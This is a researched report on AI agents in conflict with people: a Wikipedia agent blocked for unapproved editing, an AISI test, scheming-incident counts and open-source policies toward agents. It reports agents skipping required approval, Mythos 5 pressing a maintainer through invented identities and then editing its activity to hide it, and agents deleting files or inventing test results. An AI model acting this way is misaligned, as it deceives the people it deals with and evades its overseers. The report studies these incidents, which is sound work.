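Every Wikipedia article and account has a public talk page for discussion. In The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the site, the article *TomWikiAssist* reconstructs the affair from these pages. Its author used a Claude model to help analyse the longer pages, but wrote the text himself.

Volunteers review every new article, and on 6 March they recognised Tom's prose as machine-written. The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article competent and formatted just well enough to get past a casual reviewer. An editor called SecretSpectre left a standard first warning on the account's talk page, saying that the text looked like a chatbot's and might contain invented citations.

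Tom replied and added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account. The Wikipedian describes this disclosure as unprompted, but in *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026), Tom says it added the notice after the warning and concedes that the notice should have been there from the start. Tom calls SecretSpectre's warning reasonable, but complains mildly that the editor had recognised a pattern without checking any of the citations.

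Those citations were Tom's main defence. Tom wrote that it checked the details of papers against the databases that list them and compared its factual claims with the sources. A volunteer could verify the second check only by repeating it, because a database can confirm that a paper exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Another editor had already found citation errors in the Constitutional AI article, and Tom fixed them the same day.

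Tom also admitted to getting years wrong and misjudging notability, Wikipedia's term for whether a subject deserves an article. Even an article with perfect citations can fail that test. Editors have since replaced the Long Bets article with a redirect to another page.

### Why good sourcing was no defence

The editor Chaotic Enby blocked the account because Tom was running an unapproved bot. Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, mostly for routine jobs such as correcting common misspellings, and it requires operators to get approval before running them. By 2013 one bot, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles across several language editions. Volunteers could not keep up with such a bot if they had to review each edit, so they review its task beforehand and can refuse it.

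In an interview for *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu said, "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day." Volunteers have to check even accurate edits, as software maintainers do with pull requests, and Wikipedia's approval rule exists to limit that work.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a bot that corrects spelling. Tom later wrote that it had been "editing at scale", while The Wikipedian described its pace and volume as those of a human editor. Only "several" new articles are on record, which supports The Wikipedian's description. Some editors argued that Wikipedia's existing rule on bot-like editing covered agents regardless of the technology they used, and others replied that an agent could do harm without editing quickly. A slow agent still needs approval because its operator can speed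 it up or leave it running all night without telling anyone.

According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), Tom later admitted it hadn't sought approval because it disliked the slow process. If so, it knew about the rule and ignored it. Approval would have been unlikely anyway, because a Wikipedia guideline already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch.

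The approval rule has come up again since. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that Wikipedia's nonprofit host found that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit pages without disclosure or approval.

### When the block happened

Tom claimed in a blog post to have been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected, and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* repeats this. Working from the site's own pages, The Wikipedian dates the account's start to the first week of March, at most six days before it was flagged. This date is more reliable than Tom's claim because the talk pages are better evidence than an agent's memory. The only part of the story that dates back to February is a general discussion of AI agents, which editors began mid-month on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's central discussion board.

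The block must have come on 7 March or very soon afterwards. Tom's post *Being Flagged*, dated 7 March, describes the warning and the disclosure but no block. A post dated 12 March shows that Tom had already lost access to its talk page. Between the two posts, according to The Wikipedian, Tom was silent for a few days after the block, Chaotic Enby returned with a question, and Tom answered a day later.

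Some reports make the order of events unclear. Malwarebytes dates Wikipedia's general ban on machine-written text to March 2025, a year too early, which would put it before the dispute. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) gives the correct date, 20 March 2026, but first measures Tom against the policy's exceptions, even though the policy did not exist when Chaotic Enby blocked Tom.

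### The conduct complaint

A blocked account can normally still write on its own talk page. Less than a week after the block, Chaotic Enby asked on Tom's talk page what the agent's purpose had been, in case it was still running. Tom answered at length and gave its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing who is behind an account, so editors had to wonder whether an agent could break that rule by naming its own operator, and whether the name was correct.

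Chaotic Enby then asked whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or whether it had decided to do so itself. Tom replied that Jacobs had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles itself, and that Jacobs hadn't reviewed its edits before they went live. Another editor asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which Tom refused to give.

The same editor twice posted text meant to make Claude models stop responding. The first attempt, before the block, appeared to work, since the agent went quiet. The second, after Tom had returned, failed. The editor then found evidence in the public history of the agent's code that Jacobs had changed it between the two attempts. If so, Jacobs was paying some attention to his agent while it argued with Wikipedia's volunteers.

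After the second attempt Tom opened a new section on its talk page, with "Conduct concerns" in the title, and accused the editor of breaking three of Wikipedia's policies:

- **Civility.** The editor had called the agent a "clanker", a slang insult for robots.
- **Harassment.** The text meant to silence it was "targeted interference" with a contributor's ability to take part in a discussion.
- **Personal attacks.** Asking who its operator was amounted to an attack on a private individual.

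The block prevented Tom from filing this on the noticeboard where administrators handle such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing it. An administrator instead removed Tom's access to the talk page.

The first two charges would make sense for a contributor in good standing, but the agent wasn't one because it had skipped approval. The third is stronger, although Tom had created much of the problem by naming Jacobs. Editors had good reason to ask whether a person was responsible for the account, but they could have kept it blocked without locating that person's LinkedIn page.

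The editors gained little by trying to shut the model down. Chaotic Enby had already blocked the account before the second attempt, and an administrator could also close the talk page, as one soon did. Tom based its harassment charge on these attempts, and they later became the most quotable part of its story.

### What Tom wrote elsewhere

Tom then wrote about the block in a blog post, *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026). It called the block "fair" because it had been editing at scale without filing for approval, but it objected to the questions that followed. Editors had barely mentioned the edits, it wrote, and had instead asked who ran it and whether there was a human behind it. Tom said it had chosen the articles and cited verifiable sources, and was then questioned about "whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

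Tom's complaint resembles that of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, which also wanted people to judge the work and ignore who had produced it. The complaint is only partly accurate. SecretSpectre's warning and the correction of the citations were both about the edits. By the time editors asked about Tom itself, the edits had stopped, and the editors needed to know whether Tom would resume, since a block stops one account and only the operator can decide whether the agent opens another.

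Tom came close to granting this. It wrote that Chaotic Enby was probably looking for a human to hold responsible, and that this was "a reasonable thing to want". It also said that the editor who had tried to silence it had asked a fair question about what "I" meant in its messages, and that it had no clean answer. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the report that made the case widely known, calls the posts angry. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) has "furious blog rants" in its headline. *The Interrogation* is aggrieved rather than furious, and it hedges its guesses about other people's motives.

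The post's worst fault is that it reports that an administrator closed the talk page but leaves out the conduct complaint that came just before. A reader would think that Tom had been silenced for declining to answer an email.

Tom also posted on Moltbook, where it warned other agents about the text the editor had used and, according to Malwarebytes, described ways around it. Another agent replied with sympathetic advice. An editor who had read Tom's posts wrote on Wikipedia that they "genuinely feel like the end of the Internet".

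### The operator's part

According to Gizmodo, Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important material and that he thought his bot "could probably do a decent job of adding it". Malwarebytes reports that he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, which matches what Tom told Chaotic Enby. So Jacobs chose the site and the activity but left the choice of subjects to the agent.

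Jacobs was more involved in the blog posts. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that Tom write about its experience. The agent's workflow, published in *Tom's Blog* (tom-assistant), also requires a wait of 24 to 48 hours and then a review by Jacobs before a post goes up. The page says this is meant to prevent reactive posting after a rejection or a conflict, and cites the matplotlib affair as the reason.

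Malwarebytes was amused that Tom had waited 48 hours to calm down and then posted anyway. Waiting doesn't calm a language model, which will write much the same post two days later if nothing in its context changes. The wait is useful because it gives the operator time to read the draft. If Tom kept to the workflow, Jacobs read *The Interrogation* and allowed it to be posted. He may have seen nothing wrong with it, since he agreed with its complaints.

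The workflow also covered only the blog, and Tom's most combative writing in the affair was on Wikipedia talk pages.

Gizmodo concluded that the bot was "performing personhood at the behest of its owner". That is a fair description of the posts if Jacobs suggested them, but he said only that he "might have". It fits the conduct complaint less well, because nobody has shown that he asked for the complaint or saw it beforehand. Some editors wondered whether Tom was an agent at all. One of them answered that it made no practical difference, because Wikipedia would have to treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way.

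Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to the attempt to shut the agent down and to the efforts to identify him. In an interview with Adair, quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he "was surprised how upset some people got". He said people had seemed disoriented and even terrified, and that he was trying to empathise.

His surprise is a little hard to understand, because his agent's blog cited an earlier case in which an agent had enraged volunteers. He or the agent had written a rule in response, but the lesson they took was about what an agent should publish after a rejection. They don't seem to have asked whether the volunteers would want the agent's contributions.

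### The policy of 20 March

On 20 March, about two weeks after the block, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline on large language models (LLMs), under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". The stated reason is that their text often breaks the site's core content policies. The two most relevant here require every claim to be verifiable in a published source and prohibit original research. Adair reports that the previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, and that many editors had regarded it as a placeholder. The new one also covers additions to existing pages, some of which Tom had made.

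The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and may adopt some after review, provided that the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English. The first exception allows suggested rewordings, which are machine-generated, so Gizmodo is too strict in describing it as forbidding any machine-generated text.

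Gadget Review reports the vote as 40 to 2, while other accounts give 44 to 2. Adair says only that more than 40 editors took part, which fits both figures. The difference may come from counting at different times or from treating qualified support differently. The result would have been the same, because Wikipedia's editors decide such questions by consensus and both margins are wide.

The editors Adair interviewed mostly welcomed the guideline. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, liked its simplicity and said editors had long frowned on machine-written text. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, thought it wasn't strict enough. The guideline applies only to the English edition. The Wikimedia Foundation, which doesn't set editorial rules, said discussion was continuing in other languages.

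### Cause or coincidence

The first evidence for a causal link is that the administrator who had blocked Tom also proposed the guideline. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) names the proposer as Chaotic Enby, and Adair names Ilyas Lebleu, so these are evidently the same person. Lebleu told Adair that the guideline addressed problems with both humans and AI agents, and warned of the disruption that agents could cause. Lebleu had spent part of March questioning Tom on its talk page, and would surely have had the agent in mind.

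But editors had been moving in this direction for years. Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to deal with people who pasted chatbot text into articles, and its members helped Lebleu with the proposal. In August 2025 editors made it easier to delete suspected machine-written articles quickly. The Village Pump discussion of agents began about two weeks before Tom's first edit. Lebleu attributed the guideline's success to a gradual change in opinion, "with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry".

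The guideline's content also suggests that Tom was not the main reason for it. It regulates text, whoever submits it, and mentions neither agents nor bot approval. If editors had been responding mainly to this case, they would more likely have changed the bot rule, for example by stating that it applies to an agent working at human speed. They did not need a new rule to remove Tom, and the one they adopted restricts a careful human who drafts with a chatbot just as much.

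The size of the vote also suggests that Tom did not decide the outcome. Its few articles and its quarrel with one editor would have had to win over a large share of the 40 or more supporters within two weeks. The reports say when the guideline was adopted but not when it was proposed. If it was proposed before 6 March, Tom could not have been the trigger. Tom probably provided a vivid example for a change that editors would have made anyway.

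On 19 March, the day before the guideline took effect, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. This was too late for it to have had much influence on the guideline. The account was making machine-written edits to a range of articles. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, and ignored warnings. Unlike Tom, it never said what it was. It stopped when editors blocked it, and no complaint or blog post followed.

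## How often it happens: incident counts, a government test and studies of pull requests

Cases like these become public when a recipient complains openly, an operator publishes logs or a reporter covers the story. If an agent annoys someone who just deletes the message, nobody else hears about it. Several groups have tried to look beyond single cases, but none set out to measure how often agents provoke people, so their numbers are only indirect evidence of it.

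### Incidents collected from X

The largest collection of incidents comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, helped fund it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe how they built it from posts on X, formerly Twitter. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer doesn't share. They also counted behaviour that meets only half of that definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an order or lying about its work.

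Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the researchers gathered 3,391,950 posts. Each mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or for a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. To get a 5, a post needed a screenshot or transcript that looked more like scheming-related behaviour than an ordinary mistake. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

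Most of these incidents only just passed. The researchers list 516 with a score of exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only the attack on Shambaugh scored 8, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts by hand. Opus agreed with their joint verdict (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.70). Agreement might be lower on a more typical batch, because the researchers picked the 52 to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for as well as posts without any. A model can also read a screenshot correctly without being able to tell whether somebody faked it.

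Even the top-scoring incident is less certain than its score suggests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the matplotlib agent acted outside its deployer's intentions and did "material harm" to an individual. The claim about intentions depends on the anonymous operator's statement, which Shambaugh thought might be false. Shambaugh also later said that the untrue parts of the post had done him no material harm.

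### How many incidents reached strangers

The researchers sorted incidents by what the AI did and don't report how many affected people outside the operator's circle. Of the 26 different cases in their table of examples, only two plainly affected strangers. One is the matplotlib attack. In the other, an OpenClaw agent published malicious packages on NPM, a public registry of code that programmers install. In most of the rest, the agent wronged its own user, for example by deleting files or inventing test results. One agent pretended for seven hours to be a different model. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate kinds of behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how many of all 698 incidents affected strangers.

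A few incidents elsewhere in the paper hurt outsiders, but not through the content of a message. Someone tricked an agent that managed a cryptocurrency's funds into sending away tokens worth about $270,000, and the price fell by 60%, which presumably cost other holders money.

The definition also excludes much of what has angered people. An agent counts as misaligned if it departs from what its user, developer or deployer wanted, so one that infuriates a stranger while doing what its operator wanted doesn't qualify. Rob Pike got his thank-you email during the collection period, but it came from an agent that Sage had asked to perform acts of kindness, and he complained on Bluesky, where the researchers didn't look. Bryan Jacobs likewise wanted his agent to edit Wikipedia. Most of the 698 incidents seem to involve no outsider, and some of the best-known quarrels fall outside the definition,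 so the figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for cases of human escalation.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, has the same limitation. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. METR adds cases as it finds them and does not score whether an agent annoyed a stranger.

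### Why the monthly count rose

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 credible incidents in the first 32 days of the period they studied and 319 in the last 32, which is 4.9 times as many. Random variation can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The researchers also considered whether people were talking more about misbehaving AI, but posts that passed the first screening rose only by a factor of 1.7 over the same period, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3.

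Growing use could still explain the rise. OpenClaw became popular in January, shortly before the last 32-day period began on 9 February. Süddeutsche Zeitung suggested the hype around OpenClaw as one explanation, and the researchers list several new models released in the same months. Nobody knows how many agents were running, but if there were five times as many, the count would rise fivefold even if each agent behaved as before.

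Attention could also raise the count, and the comparison with general chatter doesn't rule this out. A post needs a screenshot or transcript to count, and people are more likely to save one after seeing somebody else's go viral. In February an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta AI, while she kept telling it to stop. That event accounts for 112 of the 895 credible posts. The researchers merged those posts into one incident, but they couldn't remove posts by people whom the story had encouraged to share their own bad experiences. They acknowledge that wider use and changes in reporting could each have contributed. Many users may not report what they see, and confidentiality may stop some developers from sharing transcripts, so the researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, though they can't tell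 by how much.

Later figures don't show the same steep climb. By August 2026 the Centre's observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents, according to Eastern Eye, mostly from software developers describing their own work. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports over 300 for July, nearly double the June figure. But July's total is about the same as the count for February and March, and growth at the earlier pace would have put it well above a thousand. If the Centre counted the same way throughout, the monthly number must have fallen by about half in the spring before it recovered.

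### What the AI Incident Database records

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, compiled largely from news reports. Its entry on the matplotlib case contains a short, neutral summary and lists the parties alleged to have built and deployed the agent. According to the entry, nobody had identified the operator or the model. A separate entry covers the quotations that Ars Technica published and withdrew. The database therefore counts the dispute as two incidents, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged six posts about it into one. Both choices are reasonable, but totals from the two sources aren't comparable.

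The database is useful for looking up what happened in a case, but it is a poor guide to how common such cases are. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026. He puts 11 of them in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which includes the case of Yue's inbox alongside ransomware and a phishing operation. He warns readers not to treat a group's size as a measure of frequency. For example, he went back through Kosovo's local press after reading about manipulated videos around an election there, and about 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, more than the whole agentic group.

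Entries can also be slow to appear. Yue lost her emails in February, and people were discussing the case widely on X within days, but it entered the database in this batch, at least two months later. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database held only a small fraction of their incidents. They attributed this to its reliance on news stories, which tend to cover dramatic events and measurable harm.

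### A government test and the maintainer who refused

Unlike a collection of posts, a test has a known number of attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

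To test the limits of the models' abilities, staff had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI says that the public can't get the models in this configuration. Staff hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear with earlier models that they needed to. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. The error only partly explains the behavior, since some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

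The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The 10 runs were also not independent of each other. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and another left public offers of collaboration and directions to its accounts, which later agents found and used. The overall rate of 8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent elsewhere will target a stranger.

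In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone questioned the request in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

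Shambaugh had called his own case an influence operation, but the term fits the Mythos 5 case better. MJ Rathbun used one name throughout, said what it was, and complained openly about a decision. Mythos 5 tried to make it seem that several independent people wanted the change, which is much closer to the xz-utils backdoor that Malik had compared with the matplotlib affair. Someone under pressure from invented people has little reason to suspect a language model, and so no reason to report one. A count based on what people post about AI would probably have missed this episode, which AISI discovered only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

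AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, does not settle how far the model realised that its targets were real, so it isn't clear whether the agent knew the maintainer was a real person. Mistaking the maintainer for part of the exercise would be a different error from knowing the maintainer was real and carrying on anyway, but the maintainer had to deal with the same messages in either case.

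AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Before publishing its account, it informed GitHub, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left there, and helped it notify the users they had dealt with. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR. AISI found that the behaviour caused no real-world harm, although it says a few actions had limited effects. In reaching that finding, AISI seems to have given no weight to the time and trust of the people the agents approached, who had no say in joining the test. Willison criticised the AI Village for similarly disregarding people's time and trust.

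### Why projects turn down agents' code

Studies of pull requests start from all the requests that a set of agents submitted, including those that nobody complained about. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 requests from five coding agents to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71% of them. The merge rate was lowest, at 55%, for changes meant to make code faster, the kind that MJ Rathbun submitted to matplotlib.

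To find out why requests fail, the researchers drew a random sample of 600 that projects hadn't merged. Two of them agreed on a set of categories and then assigned each request one main reason:

| Main reason | Requests | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed with no meaningful human response | 228 | 38% |
| Duplicated another pull request | 142 | 23% |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 | 17% |
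| Other reasons | 93 | 15% |
| No longer accessible | 38 | 6% |

Silence is the most common outcome but accounts for well under half of the sample. Ehsani and colleagues call it a majority in one of their summaries, but by their own figures the share is only 41%, even without the 38 requests that had disappeared. By this standard MJ Rathbun was treated fairly well, since a person read its request within the hour and explained why he was closing it.

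The researchers recorded reasons but not tone, so the study can't show how often reviewers lost their temper. It quotes one reviewer who insulted the agent Devin over its claim to have deleted 200 lines. That reviewer was probably swearing at a tool the project's own team had chosen to use. Other comments in the sample suggest similar arrangements. In one, a reviewer orders Copilot to fix a conflict or close the request. Some requests were labelled as tests not to be merged, and many duplicates may have been a team cleaning up its own work. A maintainer who gets code from an unknown agent is in a different position, but the study doesn't separate the two situations.

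The data are also old for this purpose. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), who used the same 33,596 requests in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, report that the dataset was last updated on 1 August 2025, three months before Steinberger wrote the first version of OpenClaw. Of the 675 security-related requests they identified, projects had merged 52% and closed 32% without merging, and the rest were still open. Common reasons for rejection were inactivity and missing tests. The finding about inactivity agrees with what Ehsani and colleagues found about neglect, but doesn't independently confirm it, because the 675 requests come from the same data.

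### The missing denominator

Calculating how often agents provoke people requires the number of messages and contributions they sent to strangers and the number that led to an escalation. No source gives both. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack the total number of interactions in which an AI could have misbehaved but didn't. Ehsani and colleagues have a total for contributions but didn't count bans, complaints or angry replies.

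The AI Village allows a very rough estimate of how often recipients object. Its agents claimed 157 acts of kindness by Christmas Day, and at least four recipients objected, or about one for every forty acts. The true rate could be well above or below that, because some recipients may have been annoyed and kept quiet, the tally was the agents' own, and the agents had sought out famous programmers, several of whom turned out to dislike the AI industry. In the autumn, emails from the same project had reached a few dozen charity workers and journalists, and none is known to have complained. If the rate differs this much between two campaigns by one group of agents, an average across all agents would be of little use for predicting the response to any particular email.

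Better numbers would have to come from companies. GitHub could compare agents' pull requests with the blocks and abuse reports that follow, at least for accounts openly identified as agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that AI developers' internal monitoring could establish how common particular behaviours are. But developers often don't see the replies to what their models send, and they are even less likely to see an angry post on another site.

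## How projects, platforms and the law have responded

Open-source projects began writing rules about AI before anyone had measured the problem. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found a policy on AI contributions in 245 of them, about one in eight. They looked in separate policy files, general guides for contributors and files meant for coding agents. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, and sorted all 281 by hand. When two researchers independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the labels. The search relied on keywords, so it may have missed some policies.

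Most of these rules are new. The researchers also tracked 92 separate AI policy files over time. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of all 92.

### How many projects exclude agents

Of the 281 policies, about 83% permit or encourage the use of AI in code, and 15% forbid it. Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, such as closing pull requests without review or banning users. Bans on autonomous agents account for 26 of these, which is 13.8% of the measures but only about 9% of the policies.

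The 9% understates how many projects shut agents out. In 189 of the policies, maintainers require a high level of human involvement, which usually means that a person understands the change, has tested it and can answer questions about it. An agent can't meet that condition while its operator is absent. In 78 policies, maintainers forbid AI-written comments, so an agent could not reply to a reviewer even if the project accepted its code. A few projects invite agents. The maintainers of Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, ask agents to deal with comments from the project's review bots and then reply to the bots.

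Some maintainers address agents directly. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models locally, tell any fully autonomous agent "do not contribute to this repository". They also tell it to update its memory or configuration so that it stops treating llama.cpp as a target. The second instruction suits OpenClaw agents, which remember only what they write down. The maintainers of DSPy, a library for building software that uses language models, tell agents to have their users submit the contribution instead. This would involve a person again, unless the operator has told the agent not to ask, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

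An agent must read such a rule to obey it, and Hora and colleagues write only that agents will "presumably" consult the file. In the matplotlib thread, Shambaugh told MJ Rathbun that an agent should read a project's guidelines, or at least the comments on the issue, before starting work. Even an agent that reads a rule may not follow it. The llama.cpp notice is a stranger's instruction to a model to change its own memory, and prompt injections take the same form, so an agent that resists attacks well may also ignore a legitimate request.

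### Whether matplotlib's rule came before the dispute

Matplotlib has changed its wording at least twice. The first version below comes from the guide for release 3.10.1, in 2025. Golin (2026) copied the second into an email on 23 February 2026, proposing that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt it. The third comes from Matplotlib's latest *Contributing guide*.

| Version | AI-written comments | Agents | Penalty |
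|---|---|---|---|
| Release 3.10.1 | "Be wary" of posting them | No mention | None stated |
| Copied 23 February 2026 | Do not post them | "Strictly forbidden" to post AI content through bots or agents | Possible ban or report to GitHub |
| Latest guide | Translation and proofreading allowed | No "directly interacting with the project", including issues, pull requests and comments | Possible ban or report for harmful, irresponsible use |

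Manita and Amari (2026) write in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that Shambaugh closed the pull request under a "standing prohibition" on agents. But they quote the latest version of the rule, and Golin's copy doesn't contain that wording, so it was added after the dispute. The quotation can't show what the rule was when he closed it.

The project certainly had some policy in place before the dispute. Shambaugh's first account refers to one that required a human in the loop, and Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, wrote on 12 February that the closure followed the project's published policy. The sentence forbidding bots and agents probably predates the dispute too, since it was in the guide 12 days later and neither man described the rule as new. The guide's edit history could show when it was added.

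The latest guide also includes a rule that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for tasks labelled "good first issue", like the one that started the quarrel. The 2025 guide did not include this rule, so contributors had to learn it from the discussion of the issue, as Shambaugh expected the agent to do.

A project's rules apply only to what happens on its pages. Matplotlib's maintainers could close the pull request and ban the account, but the agent posted its attack to its own blog, where even a stricter rule wouldn't have applied.

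An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, on 12 February. SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks earlier, after months of discussion, but the policy covered people who use AI tools and not agents acting on their own. A community member pointed out that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing." Manita proposed an amendment the next day. The project closed the proposal in March without merging it, and the policy still had this gap in early May. Manita co-authored the study that describes the gap, so he has an interest in it being seen as important. SymPy's contributors recognised the agent and turned it away without the amendment.

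At least one small project changed its rules because of the attack. The Amsterdam project's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* records a new requirement that all contributions come from "identifiable human participants" who accept full responsibility for them.

### Limits on volume

Manita and Amari compared the policies of six organisations: SymPy, matplotlib, the compiler project LLVM, OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation. None limits the volume of submissions with a cap, a waiting period or automatic sorting. Three acknowledge that reviewers are overloaded, but they rely on contributors to hold back.

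Other projects have gone a little further. Hora and colleagues found three that limit the number of pull requests, including Kilo Code, which asks contributors to keep no more than three open at a time. That is still a written request, and someone has to notice when a contributor ignores it. The testing tool Vitest has a more practical system, in which maintainers label a suspicious submission "maybe automated" and it closes after three days unless a person responds. Maintainers don't have to be certain, because a person they have misjudged can reply. An agent could reply too, so someone may still have to judge whether the reply came from a human.

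GitHub has acknowledged that the flood of low-quality submissions is a serious problem and has published plans to help maintainers. Projects on the site can already restrict who may open a pull request. PocketBase, a tool for building the server side of apps, has temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators because of what its maintainers call "LLM spam". Anyone else can open an issue with a link to their own copy of the code. The restriction stops unwanted pull requests from strangers but makes the project harder to join.

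Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, instead removed an incentive when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's paid bug-reporting programme in February 2026. According to Manita and Amari, reports had reached about eight times their normal rate and none of the new ones were valid, compared with more than 15% previously. Ending payments should discourage people who submit reports for money, but it would not have affected an agent like MJ Rathbun, which submitted code without being paid.

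A cap set by each project also wouldn't stop an agent that sends one pull request to each of a hundred projects. GitHub could limit such an agent more easily because it can count an account's pull requests across all projects. Even a site-wide cap wouldn't have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, which followed a single pull request.

### What a ban does to honesty

MJ Rathbun was easy to exclude because its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. If disclosure leads to immediate refusal, an operator who mainly wants code merged has a reason to hide that the contributor is an agent. Agents that follow a disclosure rule are then excluded first, while better-disguised agents get a review.

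Experience with human contributors suggests that this worry is realistic. j-bowhay posted *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy* on a forum for scientific Python projects. A SymPy participant replied that most contributors now filled in the disclosure section but often understated how much AI had done. One contributor claimed to have used AI only for discussion and review, although the tests were plainly machine-written. The participant suspected that an AI had written the disclosure too. When he pointed out the problem with the tests, the contributor deleted their GitHub account.

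In *AI/LLM discussion thread*, erentar2002 (2026) would normally favour a complete ban but also feared it would push people to hide their use of AI. A commenter in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* expected a ban to produce lying and endless accusations, and cited studies in which about a quarter of the people told to work without AI apparently used it anyway. An operator who wants their agent to build a reputation has more to gain from breaking a ban than those people, who had no material reason to cheat.

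Some rules give contributors less reason to hide their use of AI. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, requires contributors to disclose AI use and promises no penalty for it, but its maintainers reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. This makes disclosure the safer choice for a person, but an unsupervised agent has no such incentive to disclose itself to a project that bans such agents outright.

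Many coding agents add a line to each change that names them as co-author. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, require contributors to delete that line and take full ownership of the code. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it also removes one of the few signs by which a reviewer could recognise an agent's work. They also ban accounts that behave like bots, "whether they belong to a human or not", so they can act without knowing who or what runs an account.

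### Banning agents or judging the code

Some respected projects take a position similar to MJ Rathbun's demand that maintainers judge the code and ignore who wrote it. In *AI disclosure*, a thread on an internet standards mailing list, a participant reports that the developers of FRR, a package of routing software, decided that AI use should not affect whether they accept a change, since someone reviews every submission anyway and can judge whether the code is good enough. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* similarly lets maintainers close unproductive requests whether or not the contributor used AI, and block people who keep opening them.

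In the NuttX discussion, a contributor argued that the project should punish only low-value submissions, since having an agent submit a change is "a next natural step" after having AI help write it. Golin disagreed. He was happy for people to use AI to improve their English, but thought an automated submission was slop because it had no human in the loop.

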